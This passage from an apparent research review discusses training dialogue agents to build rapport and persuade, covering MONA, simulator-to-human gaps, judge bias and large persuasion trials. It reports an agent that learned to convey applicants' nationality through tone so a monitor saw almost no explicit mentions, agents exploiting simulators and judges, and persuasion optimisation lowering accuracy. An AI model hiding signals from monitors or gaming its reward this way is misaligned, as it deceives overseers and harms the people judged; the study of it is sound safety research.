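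In the third setting, an agent summarised a loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its own summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the agent learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the finances of a Welsh teacher favourably and raised doubts about an English teacher with the same figures. A monitor found almost no explicit mentions of nationality. The penalty for such mentions did not cause this behaviour, since the agent also learned it when the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions instead of penalising them. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.

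The protection disappears if approval depends on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model completed the task, the agent learned to pass on nationality again. Much of the credit assignment used for dialogue agents therefore lacks this protection. CollabLLM rates simulated continuations, the judge in SOTOPIA-RL reads the ending, and IterPO's reward model learns from actual returns. All three train on one reply at a time, but later results still affect the rewards for early turns. Fliggy's REPO comes closer to MONA because it does not reward the manager's final agreement.

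MONA does nothing about a single reply that pleases the user for bad reasons, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Of the four environments, only action-advice clearly depends on a later reward. Therapy-talk and political-questions have only one reply, and a false booking confirmation earns its good rating immediately. In these three, the overseer's judgement would have to outweigh the user's rating.

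The agent also performs worse, because it cannot learn strategies whose value the overseer fails to see. Lang and colleagues' results give some idea of this loss in dialogue, since their agent trained on whole conversations beat the one whose judge had to predict the effect of each reply. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they considered the risks still limited, but proposed it for more capable ones.

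MONA still rewards legitimate rapport if the overseer expects it to help. It would reward small talk, but not an unusual approach that wins people's trust for reasons the overseer doesn't understand. An overseer who overrates small talk would also approve it for the people who preferred REA to keep to business.

### Asking people afterwards

A trainer can also ask people later whether they stand by what happened. This comes closest to the working criterion because it concerns the person's own aims. It also does not suppress legitimate rapport, since someone who enjoyed the chat and is glad to have donated can say so.

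Users' judgments of a conversation depend on when they are asked. The transplant patient in action-advice is pleased right after skipping a dose, but the harm may take weeks to appear. A couple with a false restaurant booking will find out on the evening of the booking. A user who believes that the chatbot is always right may go on endorsing its bad advice for a long time. The wording of the question matters just as much. People rated the promise of one more thing as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it did not make them more inclined to quit the app, so a survey about quitting would not have detected this difference.

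Using these answers as a reward creates a further problem, because the agent then gains by influencing them. Liang and others propose reducing sycophancy by showing overseers the simulated consequences of a reply before they rate it. Farquhar and colleagues object that such hindsight brought the hidden signals back in the loan experiment. Rewarding later endorsement therefore conflicts with MONA, which works only if the approval is not based on results.

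A trainer could avoid the conflict by training on foresight and using later endorsement only to test the finished agent, so that the agent never practices winning endorsements. But the test would need to look at groups of users separately. Suppose 80 percent of users normally endorse their conversations, and an agent that exploits the susceptible 2 percent lowers their endorsement rate from 80 to 20 percent. The overall rate would fall only to 78.8 percent.

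## Do the learned strategies work on real people?

Most of these agents trained with simulated partners, and judge models scored many of the results. An agent can therefore appear to have learned to build rapport when it has only learned what works on the simulated partner or scores well with the judge model.

The simulated partner may be easier to persuade than a real person. Suppose real people donate with probability 0.30 whether or not the agent makes small talk, but the simulated partner donates with probability 0.30 when asked at once and 0.50 after small talk. Training will teach the agent to chat first, its success rate in simulation will rise to 0.50, and the transcripts will show warm openings followed by donations. With real people, the small talk will take up a turn without making a donation more likely.

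The judge may also be biased towards the style that training produces. Suppose small talk doesn't affect the simulated donor either, so 30% agree with or without it, but the judge misclassifies one in five refusals as agreement after a friendly conversation. Friendly conversations then have a measured success rate of 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.44, so training favours friendliness even though it doesn't increase donations.

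People who read the transcripts can tell whether the judge scored a conversation wrongly, but not whether a real person would have responded as the simulated partner did. This limits the human ratings of SOTOPIA-RL and SocialRL, because people rated conversations with simulated partners. For *IB-RL* (2026), two annotators read 200 simulated dialogues in which an agent tried to get the other party to add a business contact. Each annotator agreed with the simulator's record of consent in 92 percent of cases. The record therefore mostly matched what the simulated party said, but a real person might have answered differently.

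### How simulated partners differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The same customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulators. The table compares people and GPT-4o as customers.

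| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The simulators also tended to give all their details at once, whereas people waited for the agent to ask. An agent trained with such partners would have little incentive to ask early questions or calm anyone down.

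GPT-5.1 then rated the same conversations that people had rated. Its scores for the agent's human-likeness were higher than theirs by 55 percent of the scale's range, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. This is a problem for a rapport reward, which depends on impressions. However, the tasks were customer service, and the people were role-playing.

More capable models were not reliably more realistic customers, and prompting did not easily help. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how people behave, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and also reports a large gap between simulated and real users.

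### How small differences add up

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, ask how much such differences matter over a whole conversation. They distinguish two sources of mismatch. The first is training on fixed, logged conversations, where the agent never encounters the situations its own replies would create. For example, if a tutor makes a mistake in turn 1, logs of expert tutoring won't include the student's confusion in turn 2. The second is training with a simulator, which responds to the agent's own replies but may react differently from a person.

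For the simulator, they prove that the expected returns with real and simulated users differ by at most

R × [H × δ₀ + (H − 1) × δ₁ + … + 1 × δ_(H−1)]

Here H is the number of turns, R is the largest possible reward for one turn, and each δ measures how far the simulator's replies in that turn differ from a person's. The first δ is multiplied by H because a difference in the first turn can affect the rewards of all H turns, and the factor falls to 1 by the last turn, where a difference can affect only that turn's reward. If every δ is the same, the sum is δ × H(H + 1)/2, which grows with the square of the conversation's length. The bound for logged conversations has the same form, but each δ measures how far the new agent's replies differ from those of the agent in the logs.

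For example, suppose a simulator departs from what a person would have said in 2 percent of turns, and each turn earns a reward between 0 and 1. The chance that the conversation has gone a different way is at most 2 percent after one turn, 4 percent after two and 20 percent after ten. The error in the return over ten turns is then at most 0.02 + 0.04 + … + 0.20 = 1.1. Over twenty turns it is at most 4.2, nearly four times as much.

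The bound grows quadratically only if every turn has a reward. If the only reward comes at the end, as in the researchers' own experiments, the same reasoning gives a bound that grows linearly, limiting the error to 0.20 after ten turns and 0.40 after twenty. The actual error may be smaller, since many departures change nothing important. But the bound applies to one fixed agent. Training changes the agent and favours whatever the simulator over-rewards, so a simulator that looks accurate on ordinary conversations may be much less accurate on those the trained agent holds.

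The proposed remedy, Calibrated Interactive RL, first fits the simulator to recorded conversations. The simulator, Qwen2.5-7B, is trained to predict the user's next message from the conversation so far and the correct answer, which is not given to the agent. The simulator then stays fixed while GRPO trains a small agent, Gemma-3-4B, with a reward for the final result. The tasks were editing a document, scored by its overlap with a reference text, and working through mathematics problems.

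| Training | Editing score | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Logged conversations | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Simulator that only follows a prompt | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Fitted simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

The clearest result is in editing, where training with the prompted simulator, but not the fitted one, left the agent worse than the untrained agent. In mathematics, the 2.2-point difference between the two simulators is within the variation between runs.

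Wang and colleagues describe the fitting data as human conversations, but according to their appendix, a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, played the user both in those conversations and in the final tests. The experiment therefore shows that practising with an imitation of the test partner helps when that partner is a language model. Zhou and colleagues scored Qwen3-235B at 71.1 out of 100 for similarity to human customers, against 92.7 for people compared with one another. The prompt also told the simulated user to avoid small talk, so these agents could hardly have learned whether small talk helps.

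### Trained agents in front of people

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained one assistant with a simulator fitted to human messages from a large collection of real chatbot conversations, and another with a language model that role-played a user. Everything else was the same, including the two judge models that scored each whole conversation. Then 283 people used the assistants for writing tasks such as a blog post or a personal statement. At every turn, they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose one.

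| Assistant | Judges' score with role-playing user (0 to 100) | Judges' score with fitted simulator (0 to 100) | How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with fitted simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the judges' score by 20 points, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the untrained one. People did notice an improvement when the assistant was trained with the fitted simulator. In a separate automated test, a larger fitted simulator produced a better assistant, while a larger role-playing model made no significant difference.

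The partner may not be the whole explanation. Even with the fitted simulator as the user, the judges scored the second assistant 12 points above the untrained one. People saw no such gain, which suggests that the judges also overvalued something it had learned. (The simulated conversations covered many subjects besides writing, so the comparison is not exact.)

The trial cannot show whether an early turn helped later in the conversation. After each choice, the conversation continued from the preferred reply, so both assistants always worked from the same history, and a good opening by one helped the other just as much. The trial also did not require winning a participant's trust.

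### Rewards from real changes of opinion

Persuasion experiments are closer to the donation example because they measure the effect on the other person. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in Britain talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted seven turns on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

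The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicts the change of opinion from the conversation so far. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The reward model resembles the one in IterPO, but the opinion changes it learns from are those of real people, and the language model itself does not change.

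Selecting replies this way increased the shift in opinion by 2.32 points for two open models. For the leading commercial models, the average gain was only 0.63 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar to give much choice. Fine-tuning the open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added 0.26 points, which was not significant. A reward from real outcomes can therefore improve persuasion at least modestly. The results don't show whether the selection changed the opening turns or only the later arguments.

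Personalisation had little effect, as giving the system details such as a participant's age, politics and reasons for their view moved opinions by only 0.43 points more on average. Prompting it to supply facts and evidence made more difference, moving opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Prompting it to draw out and listen to the participant's views before arguing did significantly worse than the plain instruction. This is evidence against building rapport early, although a model told to listen may do it less well than one trained on the results of its conversations. Listening also leaves less time for arguments in a seven-turn conversation.

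The responses the reward model selected contained more claims, but the share that were accurate was 2.22 percentage points lower. The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product, since a model did not become more persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues told it to make facts up.

### Against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared leading models with people. The models followed a prompt and had no special training in persuasion. Four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether they were writing to a person or a machine. The table gives the results on political opinions, in points on the 0 to 100 scale.

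| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved | Further shift achieved by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had picked the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Forty-three of them later practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

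The AI no longer did better than the coached debaters when the researchers had it write about 55 words per message instead of 294 and wait 92 seconds before sending each one. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points, while their ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by 6.8 and 6.4.

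Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from the amount of information. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in effect. But the slower AI also seemed less understanding, so the experiment does not rule out a smaller contribution from rapport. Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, shared values, or open questions and listening did no better than those who said they had relied on facts, which is consistent with the researchers' conclusion.

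In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI was told to explain what a donation achieves, but participants also found it more empathetic and enjoyable than the canvassers, and the experiment didn't include a slowed-down version of the AI. The cause of the AI's larger effect is therefore less clear than it was for political opinions.

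Most of the effect on opinions had faded after five to ten months. Among participants who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, participants received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. A single conversation may be too short to build a lasting relationship. All the persuaders were strangers who communicated only in text, and a friend or doctor writing to someone they know may gain more from trust.

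### Swapping the openings

None of these trials shows whether a trained agent's opening causes its later success. A more direct test would have either the trained or the untrained model speak for the first two turns, then have either model take over with the full transcript. Participants would be randomly assigned to one of the four combinations and would not know about the switch.

The table shows four possible results, with invented percentages of people who donate.

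| Result | Untrained throughout | Trained opening, untrained ending | Untrained opening, trained ending | Trained throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| D | 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Comparing the agent before and after training would show the same rise from 30 to 40 percent in each case. In result A, the opening produces the whole gain no matter who asks for the money, as one would expect if it builds goodwill. In result B, the agent has only learned to end the conversation better, for example by wording its request well.

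Result C suggests a two-part plan. The trained agent may ask what the person cares about and later describe the matching part of the charity's work, while the untrained model doesn't use the answer. Result D means either improvement is enough. A trained ending might make up for a poor opening, much as Zhu, Jin and colleagues' agents became better at recovering from errors.

Result C could also arise because the untrained model handles an unfamiliar opening badly, or because people notice a change of tone. To check, a third model or a human fundraiser could finish conversations opened by the trained and untrained models. If the trained model's opening still helps only when the trained model also finishes the conversation, a plan that spans the opening and ending is more likely.

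The donation rate has to include everyone who starts a conversation, including those who leave early. Suppose 30 people in 100 would donate after either opening, but the trained opening drives away 25 of the 70 who wouldn't. The rate among those who stay is then 30 out of 75, or 40 percent, even though the charity gets no more donations.

The test should limit the number of words per message in all four combinations. Otherwise a trained agent could win by writing more and so supplying more information, as the fast AI did against the debaters. The test should also vary the number of turns allowed, because the agents of Zhu, Jin and colleagues lost their advantage when they had only a quarter of their turns. If a warm opening helps in ten turns but not in four, the strategy works only on people who have time for a longer conversation.

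Both models can first be tested inexpensively with simulated users that neither was trained with. *MIMESIS* (2026) also tests trained agents with a different simulated user. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, changing the simulated user revealed the same weakness as the trial with people. Human raters should then score the warmth of the opening before they see how the conversation ended, so that a donation does not influence their scores.

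The test needs about 350 people per combination to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 30 and 40 percent. Distinguishing result C from a simple sum of two separate effects requires about 680 per combination, or 2,700 in total, for a single conversation length. A test of that size is feasible, since the fundraising experiment had 2,888 participants. A double-blind trial of two trained customer-service agents in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) collected 239 chats from 36 people, which is enough to reliably detect only differences of about 18 percentage points or more.

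Some weeks later, the researchers should ask participants whether they regret the donation and let them take it back. Suppose 40 people in 100 donate after talking to the agent trained throughout and 14 of them withdraw, while 30 in 100 donate after talking to the untrained agent and 2 withdraw. The charity keeps 26 donations from the first group and 28 from the second. If withdrawals are just as common when only the opening is trained, the opening probably caused the regret. If they are common only when the ending is trained, the pressure probably came with the request. Measuring whether opinions fade, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, would not settle this, because people can forget an argument without feeling misled.
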